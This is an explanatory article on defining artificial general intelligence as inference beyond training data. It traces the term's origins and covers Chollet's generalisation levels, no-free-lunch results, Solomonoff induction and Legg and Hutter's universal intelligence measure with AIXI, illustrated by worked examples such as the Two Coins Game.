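# Artificial general intelligence defined as inference beyond training data, and the "infinitely general" agent

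## The definition, its origin and its basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence that works across many kinds of problem, whereas "narrow" AI handles one kind, such as chess or speech recognition. Most people take AGI to mean a machine with all the cognitive abilities of an adult human. The writer Calum Chace, who co-hosts the London Futurists Podcast and wrote up its interview with Ben Goertzel, the cognitive scientist who did most to spread the term, reports that Goertzel defines it differently, as a machine that can make inferences well beyond its training data (what it learned from before being tested). According to Chace, the upper limit is an "infinitely general" AI, which could achieve any computable reward function in any computable environment, and human intelligence looks narrow by comparison.

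Both statements are Chace's paraphrases. The interview appeared in March 2023 as *Creating Benevolent Decentralized AGI, with Ben Goertzel*, and even the blurb for that episode gives the usual definition of AGI, "a machine with all the cognitive abilities of an adult human".

Goertzel's words elsewhere come close to the paraphrase. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, an interview from after the release of OpenAI's GPT-5, he said that AGI informally means a system that generalises "roughly as well as people can", including leaps beyond what its makers taught it. He said the mathematical theory deals with the ability to achieve "arbitrary computable goals" in arbitrary computable environments, and that humans are not very far along by that measure. As examples, he said he cannot run a maze in 750 dimensions, let alone prove a randomly generated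 theorem 10,000 characters long. He had made the same point with a 275-dimensional maze in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3*, where he also described the leap as carrying knowledge into a domain that seems to humans different in kind from the ones a system was built or trained for.

According to Chace, Goertzel avoids comparisons with humans because the human level is arbitrary, useful to economists and sociologists but less so to mathematicians. Yet "roughly as well as people" is a comparison with humans. The two are consistent if one distinguishes the kind of ability from how much of it an agent has. Goertzel is interested in generalisation, meaning good performance on cases that were not in the training data. Human performance is a familiar level of that ability, and the infinitely general agent represents its upper extreme.

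### How the term arose

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which discusses arms races. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious. His criterion was whether they could replace people in work such as running a mine or planning a battle, and it had nothing to do with generalisation.

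Goertzel learned of this paper only years later. In a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he described how the term was coined a second time. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he said this title was too provocative because narrow AI is real too. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used "Strong AI", but that term already had another meaning in philosophy, where it concerns whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel therefore emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel adopted it, although he thought it lacked pizazz.

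Accounts differ on who suggested the term and on whether the book dates from 2005, 2006 or 2007. Peter Voss, another AI researcher in the discussion, recalled that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the term together, according to the blog post *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019). By 2020 Goertzel was no longer sure whether Legg or Voss had suggested it. Pei Wang, a contributor to the book, wanted "general artificial intelligence", which follows the Chinese word order. Legg and Voss liked that "artificial general intelligence" echoed the "g factor", the psychologists' name for the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

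The people who chose the name "artificial general intelligence" were thinking more about learning than about replacing workers. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) includes several of their definitions among its roughly seventy. Voss's entry defines intelligence as the skills needed to acquire knowledge in a wide range of domains, "the ability to learn anything". Goertzel's, from a 2006 book, is "Achieving complex goals in complex environments".

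None of them proposed to build a machine without limits. In a 2011 post, Goertzel objects to the word "general" because every real system will be better at some problems than at others, so none will ever be totally general. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field that shares the book's title, Wang (2007) responds to critics who sometimes attack AGI as the project of solving every problem. Wang replies that no AGI research has that aim, and cites a text written with Goertzel in which they claim only that an AGI has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience".

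The infinitely general agent comes from mathematics. Around the time of the email discussion, Legg was starting a doctorate with Marcus Hutter, a theorist who was working out what a perfectly general agent would be. Goertzel summarised the result in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ben Goertzel* (2020). He said that Hutter had described a truly general intelligence, called AIXI, under the assumption that environments and reward functions are computable, and had shown that it is possible in theory but would need infinite computing power. Full generality is therefore out of reach within physics as we know it.

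Fridman, not Goertzel, introduced the phrase "infinitely general" in that conversation, as an explanation of "general". It appears in one of his lines in AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, a transcript of the same exchange that marks changes of speaker with dashes. Goertzel said "yeah" and moved on to the word "intelligence". His own expressions are "truly general" and, in the Info-Tech interview, "utterly general". All three phrases express the same idea.

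### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, explain the vocabulary of this theory with a toy example called the Two Coins Game. Somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle, a player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. The player keeps both coins, worth a dollar, if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise. The game then repeats with two new coins.

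The player is the *agent*. Everything that tosses coins and pays out money is the *environment*, which in general is whatever receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The guess is the *action*, and the way the coins landed is the *observation*. The *reward* is a number that measures how well the agent is doing, here 0 or 1. Over time these form a history: observation, reward, action, observation, reward, action, and so on. Formally, an agent is a rule that takes the history so far and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. An environment is a rule that takes the history and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter put no condition on how either works internally, so a person pressing buttons on a keyboard counts as an agent.

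With two fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. An agent that always guesses 1 therefore earns 50 cents a round on average, and no other strategy does better.

The reward channel is there to solve a practical problem, namely how to tell an agent what its goal is without assuming that it understands language. Animal trainers face the same problem and solve it with treats. In one sense the goal never changes (get more reward), but what earns reward can be anything at all: winning a game, solving a puzzle, guessing coins. It follows that whoever fixes the environment has also fixed the goal. Suppose the game paid for wrong guesses instead of right ones. The coins would be the same, but in Legg and Hutter's terms this would be a different environment. "Any computable reward in any computable environment" is thus really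 a single demand, since the rewards come as part of the environment. (Goertzel himself is unhappy with reward as the measure of intelligence.)

*Computable* means that some computer program could calculate the thing in question, given enough time and memory. Legg and Hutter require only that an environment's probabilities be computable, so games of chance qualify. No program can generate a typical endless sequence of random coin tosses, but a program can calculate the odds of each toss. Some of the excluded environments have no finite description, so nobody could use a computer to test an agent in one. Without the restriction, most environments would also have little structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter add that, when they wrote, there was no evidence that the physical universe falls outside the computable class.

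### Training data and priors

The coins in the game may also be weighted. Legg and Hutter say only that an intelligent agent would notice this after some rounds and change its strategy. A worked example shows what the agent needs in order to notice.

Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses, that both coins are fair or that both land heads 80% of the time. In the weighted case, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in 32%, so the better guess is 2. A *prior* is the weight an agent gives to each hypothesis before it sees any data. A sceptical agent starts with a weight of 10% on weighted coins, and a less sceptical one starts with 25%. Both begin by guessing 1. The coins then show two heads in each of three rounds. After each round, the agents update their weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by the probability of the result under that hypothesis and rescaling the weights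 to sum to one. The sceptic's weight on weighted coins rises from 10% to 22%, then 42%, then 65%. Guessing 2 becomes the better bet once that weight passes about 44%, so the sceptic switches after the third round. The other agent reaches 46% after the first round and switches then.

Both agents saw the same coins and calculated correctly, but they acted differently because they started with different assumptions. Any inference beyond the data depends on such assumptions, which Legg and Hutter illustrate with an example from IQ tests. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10. But the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. People say 10 because they prefer the simpler rule, a preference known as Occam's razor. A prior expresses such a preference in numbers.

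The *training data* in the Two Coins Game would be the record of all the rounds an agent played before its test. If the test uses the same coins, the agent needs to generalise only in a weak sense, because the same process produces the new tosses. If the test uses differently weighted coins or a different payout rule, the new cases are *out of distribution*, meaning that a different process produced them. Legg and Hutter give an example from chess. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM computer built for chess, would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

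### Three families of definition

Definitions of AGI fall into three broad families. Under *human parity* definitions, a machine counts as AGI when it matches human cognitive abilities. METR's *AGI*, a short survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives this as the common usage. Under economic definitions, the test is output, such as the share of valuable work a machine can do, the profit it earns (one proposed threshold is $100 billion) or the growth it brings (one proposed threshold is 10% for the world economy). Under generalisation definitions, including Goertzel's, the test is how far a machine can get beyond what it has learned. The families overlap somewhat, as in Gubrud's 1997 definition, which refers to both the human brain and the replacement of human work.

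The choice between the two definitions matters because a system can meet one and fail the other. Goertzel gave an example in the Info-Tech interview. He had seen Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggest that a system able to do 95% of human jobs might deserve the name AGI. Goertzel accepted that use of the term and agreed that such a system could be enormously useful. But if it can do those jobs because its makers trained it in every one of them, it meets the economic definition without having shown that it can take big leaps beyond its training. Conversely, a program might quickly master unfamiliar mazes in any number of dimensions but be unable to hold a conversation or earn money. It would generalise well, in some respects better than any human, but would be nowhere near human parity.

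Even the coin game produces this split. One agent always guesses 1, while another counts the heads and adjusts its guesses. On fair coins, the fixed rule earns 50 cents a round, the most any agent can earn, and the counting agent at best equals it. No one could tell from scores on fair coins that the counting agent has an ability the other lacks. With coins that land heads 80% of the time, the fixed rule earns only 32 cents a round, while the counting agent gradually reaches 64.

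## What counts as an inference beyond the training data

New tosses of the same coins, tosses of differently weighted coins, and mazes are all outside the training data of the agent in the Two Coins Game, though a maze is also a new kind of problem. An agent that handles new tosses well may fail in a maze, so anyone who claims that a machine infers beyond its data has to specify how far.

### New to the system and new to its developers

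Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, ranked systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, described these levels:

| Level of generalisation | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Only cases in which nothing is uncertain | A noughts-and-crosses program that runs through every position |
| Local | New cases from a known source, after many examples | A classifier that tells new photographs of cats from new photographs of dogs |
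| Broad | A wide category of related tasks, including situations its creators could not foresee | A robot that enters a random kitchen and makes a cup of coffee |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Humans, and possibly other intelligent species |
| Universal | Any task that something could practically tackle in our universe | None |

At the lowest level, Chollet denies that a sorting program with a proof of correctness generalises, even when it sorts lists that nobody has ever written down, because the proof covers every case in advance. He does not consider universality, at the other end, a reasonable goal for AI, and he reserves "generality" for extreme generalisation across the range of tasks that fit within human experience. Goertzel's leap into a domain that seems different in kind belongs at this extreme level. The infinitely general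 agent lies above even a universal agent, since some computable environments would take more time and memory to run than our universe has.

Chollet also distinguishes two kinds of generalisation by whom a situation is new to. *System-centric* generalisation is the ability to handle situations the system has not met, while *developer-aware* generalisation requires that the developer has not met them either. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. The program had learned nothing beforehand, so every puzzle was new to it. But a developer who knows what such tests contain can solve the puzzles in the abstract and write the solution into the code. Chollet argues that in such cases the developers are solving the test, not the AI.

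Humans do well at both kinds. They adapt quickly to things they have not personally seen, and they handle situations, such as driving a car, that no human met while the species was evolving. Goertzel's informal definition requires the developer-aware kind, because it calls for leaps beyond what a system's makers taught it.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

People often draw the line using the statistical distinction between *interpolation*, which fills the gaps between known examples, and *extrapolation*, which goes beyond them. Many add that learning systems are good at interpolation and bad at extrapolation.

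The usual exact definition uses the *convex hull* of the training data. For points on a flat sheet, this is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. In general, it is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. According to *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020), a model probably interpolates when a test point falls inside the hull and probably has to extrapolate when the point falls outside.

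Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that in practice new cases almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. A picture has one dimension for each pixel, so even the small images of handwritten digits in MNIST have 784. Their argument starts from an older theorem about points scattered evenly in a *d*-dimensional ball. As *d* grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of *N* earlier ones goes to 0 if *N* is below 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, and to 1 if *N* is above it. At 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. This happens because high-dimensional shapes have nearly all their volume close to the surface. In 100 dimensions, the outer 5% of a ball's radius holds 99.4% of its volume, so a new point will usually lie outside the hull of the earlier ones.

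Real pictures do not fill a ball evenly, so the three researchers checked three standard image collections. They also checked whether more test pictures fall inside the hull when each picture is represented by the 512 numbers that a trained image-recognition network converts it into. With 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, between 90% and 95% of the test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. With 30 numbers, the share was 14% for MNIST, 1% for the large ImageNet collection and zero for CIFAR. Yet networks classify such test pictures very well, so by this definition image recognition is extrapolation, and extrapolating does not imply poor performance.

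A clock face suggests that this refutes only the definition, not the contrast. If the twelve hour marks are the training data, the point on the rim halfway between 12 and 1 intuitively lies between two known cases. But it falls just outside the hull of the marks, which is a twelve-sided polygon. Adding marks elsewhere on the rim never helps, because no point on a circle is a weighted average of other points on the circle. Yet the same point is easy to interpolate if it is described by its angle. Balestriero and colleagues similarly found that when data vary along a single curved line, the number of examples needed to enclose new cases depends on how many dimensions the curve bends through, even though one number is enough to locate a point on it.

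Their results therefore count against using the convex hull as the boundary, and their abstract presents them as a challenge to the current definition as an indicator of how well a system generalises. Other researchers have kept the distinction between inside and outside but moved the boundary. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024), which is about where an optimiser may trust a learned model, cites the 2021 argument, suggests that the hull may be too restrictive, and uses an enlarged one. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) gives a reason why being outside the hull need not matter much. Training divides the inside of the hull with boundaries between classes, such as cats and dogs, and these boundaries continue outside it, where the model uses them to classify new pictures.

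The convex hull is the wrong tool for defining AGI. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that high-dimensional data require extrapolation outside the hull even when the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. A new cat photograph would then count as a step beyond the data, although it needs only local generalisation, and Goertzel plainly means more than that.

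### Why data never fix their own continuation

Whether the point on the clock lies "between" the others depends on how one describes the points, and the points alone do not determine which description to use. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 has the same problem, because the rule 2*k* and Legg and Hutter's alternative polynomial both fit all four numbers.

That polynomial, which continues with 58, looks like a lucky find, but there is a recipe for it. It equals

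2*k* + 2(*k* − 1)(*k* − 2)(*k* − 3)(*k* − 4).

The product on the right is zero for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and 4, so it doesn't change the known numbers. At *k* = 5 it is 24, so the next term is 10 + 2 × 24 = 58. Replacing the multiplier 2 with another number *c* makes the next term 10 + 24*c*, which can be any number, depending on *c*. For example, *c* = 1/24 gives 11 and *c* = −1 gives −14.

However many numbers are given, infinitely many rules fit them and disagree about the next one. If the fifth number is 10, the polynomial that gives 58 is ruled out, but adding a factor (*k* − 5) produces a new family of rules that agree on all five numbers and disagree on the sixth. A person who answers 10 after seeing only the first four numbers relies on something those numbers do not contain.

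### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that a learner that treats all possibilities alike cannot make up for its lack of prior assumptions with a clever learning method.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a short version of the no-free-lunch argument. An unknown rule labels each of the sixteen four-digit binary strings, from 0000 to 1111, as 0 or 1. There are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, such rules. A learner sees the labels of eight strings and has to guess the rest. Of the possible rules, 256 fit the labels it has seen. For any unseen string, 128 of those rules give the label 0 and 128 give the label 1. If all rules are equally likely, every guess has a 50% chance of being right, whatever method produced it. With *n* possible labels, the expected share of errors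 is (*n* − 1)/*n*, the same as for random guessing.

The proof depends on the assumption that all rules are equally likely, which Lattimore and Hutter dispute. Under this assumption, the known labels are no evidence about the unknown ones. Someone who held it would conclude, after a thousand years of blue skies, that the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Lattimore and Hutter argue that real problems have structure, and that a learner that expects structure can do better than guessing.

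Another version of the theorem doesn't rely on averages. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, cite a result that for every learner there is some task on which it probably does badly while another learner does perfectly. Structure in real tasks can't make this theorem false, only make the bad tasks rare among those a learner will meet.

An older objection is that we have no reason to believe the world will stay structured except that it has been so far. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, acknowledge that critics find this reasoning circular, as David Hume did in the eighteenth century. They answer that any agent, animal or machine must exploit structure to learn at all, and that we observe plenty of it. This is a good reason to build learners that expect structure, but it doesn't prove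 that the structure will continue.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The standard definition of "structure" comes from computer science and uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record itself can produce it.

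Almost all strings resemble the coin tosses, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. At most one string in about 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. This gives another explanation of the no-free-lunch result, since a rule picked at random from all possible rules almost never has a pattern to find.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data are very different from random data and that neural networks suit them. They used trained networks to compress the labels of ordinary datasets to well below the size that random labels would need. They also rearranged tables of data, such as airline delays, as images and showed that networks designed for vision could learn from them, although the tables had no spatial layout. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, gave higher probability to number sequences with simpler rules. Untrained networks of the same design tended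 to do the same, so the preference is partly built in before training.

The definition depends on the choice of programming language, or *reference machine*, because program length varies with it. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets the new machine simulate the old one. Legg and Hutter consider this constant small for reasonable machines. It hardly matters for very long objects, but it can matter a great deal for four numbers, because in a language with a one-letter command for the polynomial above, 58 would be the simple answer.

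Nor does a preference for simplicity rescue a learner from badly chosen examples. Lattimore and Hutter return to the sixteen strings and suppose that the true label is just the first digit. A learner that picks the simplest rule sees the labels of the first eight strings, from 0000 to 0111. All are 0. The simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", and it is wrong about every one of the other eight. Had somebody chosen the training strings by tossing a coin, the learner would very likely have found the true rule. The world in this example is simple, and the learner is right to expect simplicity, yet it fails completely because its test cases come from a part of the world its training left out. (With only sixteen strings, the result depends somewhat on the reference machine.)

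### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for short programs into a complete method of prediction. It works as follows:

1. Choose a reference machine and consider every program it could run.
2. Give a program of length *L* bits the weight 2^(−*L*), which is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit.
3. Strike out every program whose output conflicts with the data so far.
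4. For each possible next symbol, add up the weights of the remaining programs that produce it, and predict in proportion to these totals.

Suppose that on some machine the program for 2*k* takes 20 bits and the program for the polynomial takes 40. Both fit the data 2, 4, 6, 8, but the first has 2²⁰ times the weight of the second, so between these two the method favours 10 over 58 by about a million to one. It does not rule 58 out, and if 58 is the next number, the program for 2*k* is eliminated and the polynomial gets part of its share of the weight.

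The method is attractive largely because it limits the number of mistakes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves this in a few lines. If the shortest program for the true sequence has *K* bits, the predictor gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^(−*K*), because that program alone contributes that much. Suppose the predictor always guesses the symbol it gives the highest probability. Whenever it guesses wrong, it has given the true symbol a probability of one half or less, so its probability for the true sequence up to that point at least halves. Since this probability can never fall below 2^(−*K*), the predictor can make at most *K* wrong guesses. For a 20-bit program, that means no more than 20 in an infinite sequence. When the sequence involves chance, no predictor can avoid errors altogether, but Rathmanner and Hutter give a comparable bound. The expected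 sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities is less than *K* ln 2 plus a constant, where *K* is now the complexity of the true probabilities.

The limit applies to the number of errors, not to when they occur. A sequence may be easy to predict for a million steps, then change and cause most of the errors at once. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore give a second bound, on the errors still to come. Its main term is the complexity of the true environment given the data already seen, which is the length of the shortest program that specifies the environment when it can use those data as input. Their example is an image that takes a million bits to describe and is repeated endlessly. The bound is on the order of a million errors before the image first appears, but tiny after it has appeared once, because a program can then copy it from the data.

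This quantity roughly measures how far "beyond" the training data an inference goes. A long record of coin tosses already contains nearly everything there is to know about further tosses of the same coins. For newly weighted coins, the learner lacks a few bits that describe the weighting. For a maze, it lacks nearly the whole description, apart from anything useful the coins taught it about mazes.

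Rathmanner and Hutter call the prior in Solomonoff's method "completely objective". The philosopher Sterkenburg disagrees in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), because choosing a reference machine means choosing a prior, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one machine over another. He adds that no computer can carry out the method in full, and that every learner a computer can run needs restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. In his view, calling those assumptions a preference for simplicity adds little, since any predictor favours what can be described briefly in *some* language.

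Sterkenburg's argument is stronger where the dispute matters for AGI. With enough data from one computable source, Solomonoff predictors on different machines all approach the true probabilities, so the choice of machine matters less and less. With little data the choice still matters, and an inference well beyond the training data has little relevant data to draw on. Such an inference depends heavily on its prior, whether that came from evolution, a programmer or earlier training, so the question of whether a machine can infer beyond its data has no simple yes-or-no answer. One can ask instead how far it can infer, and in which kinds of environment its assumptions work well.

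### When the training data include much of the internet

Judging whether an inference goes beyond the training data requires knowing what those data contain, and for large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text, often nobody does. A model that continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 may have inferred the rule, or the sequence may have appeared many times in its training data. Similarly, a domain that seems new to the user may be close to something the model was trained on. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, attributes these models' ability to handle some changes of subject to the extent of their training data, and adds that performance can drop abruptly when the change is severe, such as a switch to another language or to specialised jargon.

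In Chollet's examples, the developer knows things that the system has not encountered. With large language models, the reverse can also be true, because their training sets are so large that they include text no developer has read. A puzzle that nobody in the laboratory has seen may still be in the training data, so the developers' surprise at an answer is poor evidence that the puzzle was new to the model.

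Researchers have tried two ways around this. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment with a small model whose training data are known. The model learned, letter by letter, from children's stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no spelling mistakes. The experimenters then added typing errors to a chosen share of the words. They could be confident that the errors were new to this model, but typing errors are only slightly novel, and the experimenters could not be as confident with a model trained on text from the web.

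*OODBench* (2026) still uses large models, and estimates how much its test resembles their training data. Its pictures include odd pairings of image and category, and objects that are not the main subject. It concludes from the training data of open models, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of such models have an overlap of no more than 5% with its pictures. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of closed models, so the paper has to infer their overlap from the open ones. Even a reliable figure of this kind would show only that the particular cases are rare in the training data, not that the kind of problem is new.

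In 2019, Chollet warned that unlimited training data let experimenters "buy" skill, which hides how well a system generalises. His remedy is to count the experience a system uses as well as the skill it gains. Another remedy is to generate problems after training has ended, so that neither the model nor its makers can have seen them. But a new maze from a familiar family of mazes still requires only local generalisation. A test for Goertzel's kind of leap needs problems whose underlying rule is also new.

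## The infinitely general agent in formal terms

A test is sure to contain new rules if it includes every rule a computer can follow. Legg and Hutter's measure, *universal intelligence*, does this by taking an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. It formalizes their definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent with the highest score, AIXI, is the best-studied candidate for an infinitely general AI.

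### The value of an agent in one environment

Legg and Hutter write π for the agent, μ for the environment and o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂… for the history of observations, rewards and actions. π and μ are functions that give probabilities for what comes next, so together they determine the probability of every possible history.

The agent's score is the sum of its rewards, so it depends on how many cycles are counted. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles, the first has 90 and the second 36. The second catches up at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles it has 936 while the first has 900.

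The usual solution is to discount the future, multiplying a reward *i* cycles ahead by γ^*i* for some γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 when it is ten cycles away and as 0.004 when it is a hundred away, so the agent effectively plans about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter reject this because for every such horizon some task needs a longer one. They also want a single measure, whereas discounting gives a different measure for each γ. Instead, they require that the total reward an environment pays out never exceeds 1. The value of agent π in environment μ is then simply its expected total reward:

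*V*(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

Here E stands for the average over all possible histories, weighted by their probabilities.

The original coin game breaks this rule, since it can pay a dollar a round forever. It satisfies the rule if a correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. Always guessing 1 then has an expected total of 0.5 with fair coins. With coins that land heads 80% of the time, it has an expected total of 0.32, against 0.64 for always guessing 2. With these weighted coins, an agent that guesses 1 for three rounds and 2 from then on can expect 0.36, while one that switches after a single round can expect 0.48. Both end up making the best guess every round, but the slower one earns less because it switches later. The delay would hardly matter in an environment that spread its rewards equally over a thousand rounds, so the timing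 of each environment's rewards takes the place of a discount rate.

### Why the goal is part of the environment

Chace's write-up of the Goertzel interview, *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, applies "any" separately to rewards and environments, although an environment already includes its rewards. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, describes an environment as a combination of *dynamics* (how the world changes and what the agent perceives of it) and a reward function. If one program can compute the dynamics and another the rewards, a third can run both together, so the combination is itself a computable environment. A list of all computable environments therefore contains every computable goal in every computable world.

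Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this is a simplification. Rewards for particular agents are not built into the universe. Something has to interpret its state as good or bad, as pain does when a person touches something hot. A more accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent. They fold the goal system into the environment for convenience. They could not put it inside the agent, because a perfect agent that controlled its own rewards would give itself the maximum, which they compare to a human taking drugs. The three-part model also answers the objection that nothing in the universe need limit total reward to 1, since the limit applies only to the goal system.

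### What "computable" excludes

The measure covers the class *E* of all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1. There are only countably many programs but uncountably many ways to assign probabilities to histories, so by count *E* leaves out almost all of these.

One excluded environment tosses a coin whose chance of landing heads is a number that no program can calculate. Leaving it out matters very little, because *E* contains a coin whose chance of heads agrees with that number to 20 decimal places, and no feasible number of tosses would distinguish the two coins. Another excluded environment shows the agent a computer program in each cycle and rewards it for correctly answering whether the program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this question in every case, so no program can run this environment. This exclusion matters, because a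 computable imitation would give wrong answers to infinitely many questions.

Legg and Hutter consider the first kind of case the relevant one for physics. They say that chaotic and quantum systems can be extremely hard to compute, but that no standard physical law is uncomputable. They add that even if the universe were uncomputable, computable approximations to it would still be very accurate in a huge range of situations, so an agent that copes with *E* would most likely cope with the universe too. Genewein and colleagues make the same assumption and note that it has critics, such as the physicist Roger Penrose, who has suggested that consciousness may require uncomputable physics. A more awkward omission, they point out, is that *E* contains no environment in which the agent meets another AIXI, because AIXI is itself uncomputable.

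The remaining class is still much broader than those usually studied in machine-learning theory. Theorists often assume that an environment's rules never change, or that what happens next depends only on the current state. *E* includes environments that break both assumptions, and environments that contain other intelligent beings, as long as those beings are computable.

### Weighting the environments

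An agent's performance in infinitely many environments has to become one number, and nobody can give infinitely many environments equal weights that add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give environment μ the weight 2^(−*K*(μ)), where *K*(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight. The programs are written in a code in which no program is the beginning of another, which ensures that all the weights add up to at most 1. The universal intelligence of agent π is then

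Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in *E*. (Υ is the Greek capital upsilon.) The score lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor. An agent that does not know which environment it is in should prefer simple hypotheses, so a measure of intelligence should reward this preference on average, even if it sometimes leads to disaster. In their example, someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player gets each note they say yes to. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will be saying yes every time, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A dim player who never noticed the pattern might say no and survive. The intelligent player still scores higher on Υ, other things being equal, because the game without the gun has a shorter description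 and therefore carries more weight.

The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An environment can have a very complicated structure and still be easy, for example if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the measure. Any such measure must still weight environments unevenly, because infinitely many weights can have a finite sum only if nearly all of them are tiny. A few environments will therefore count more than almost all the others, and Occam's razor is one way to choose them. Legg and Hutter defend it by saying that people generally consider it rational and that IQ tests already depend on it. This shows that the choice is conventional, but not that it is the only reasonable one.

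### A specialist, a generalist and Deep Blue

The weights strongly favour breadth. For example, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist is perfect in the 10-bit environment and useless in the others, while a generalist is mediocre in the two simpler ones and poor in the third.

| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's value | Specialist's term | Generalist's value | Generalist's term |
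|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.0750 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0156 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Total | | | 0.001 | | 0.091 |

The generalist's total is about 93 times the specialist's. With equal weights, their averages would be close, at 0.40 and 0.33. Raising the generalist's value in the simplest environment from 0.6 to 0.61 would add more to its score than the specialist gets for a perfect value in the hardest one.

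Legg and Hutter use the same reasoning to rank Deep Blue, the chess computer, below a very crude learning program. The program keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. In 90% of cycles it takes the action that has brought the most reward after the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. It would play chess very badly, but chess takes many bits to describe, so it has a tiny weight in the score. Deep Blue does not exploit even trivial regularities in simpler environments. Some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does, but they add the same amount to every agent's score and so don't affect the ranking. Legg and Hutter argue for this ranking without calculating the scores, since no program can compute *K* in general.

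Legg and Hutter then improve the crude learner in two steps. In one environment, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The crude learner does not remember its previous action, so it cannot learn to alternate, but a version with a longer memory can. Another environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward and climbing earns none, but sliding down earns sixteen times as much as resting would. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, except for occasional random climbs, whereas one that plans two steps ahead will climb. Each improvement raises Υ. Legg and Hutter leave open how high humans would score. Since much of the brain is specialised for human senses, they wonder whether people would do so much better than some learning algorithms.

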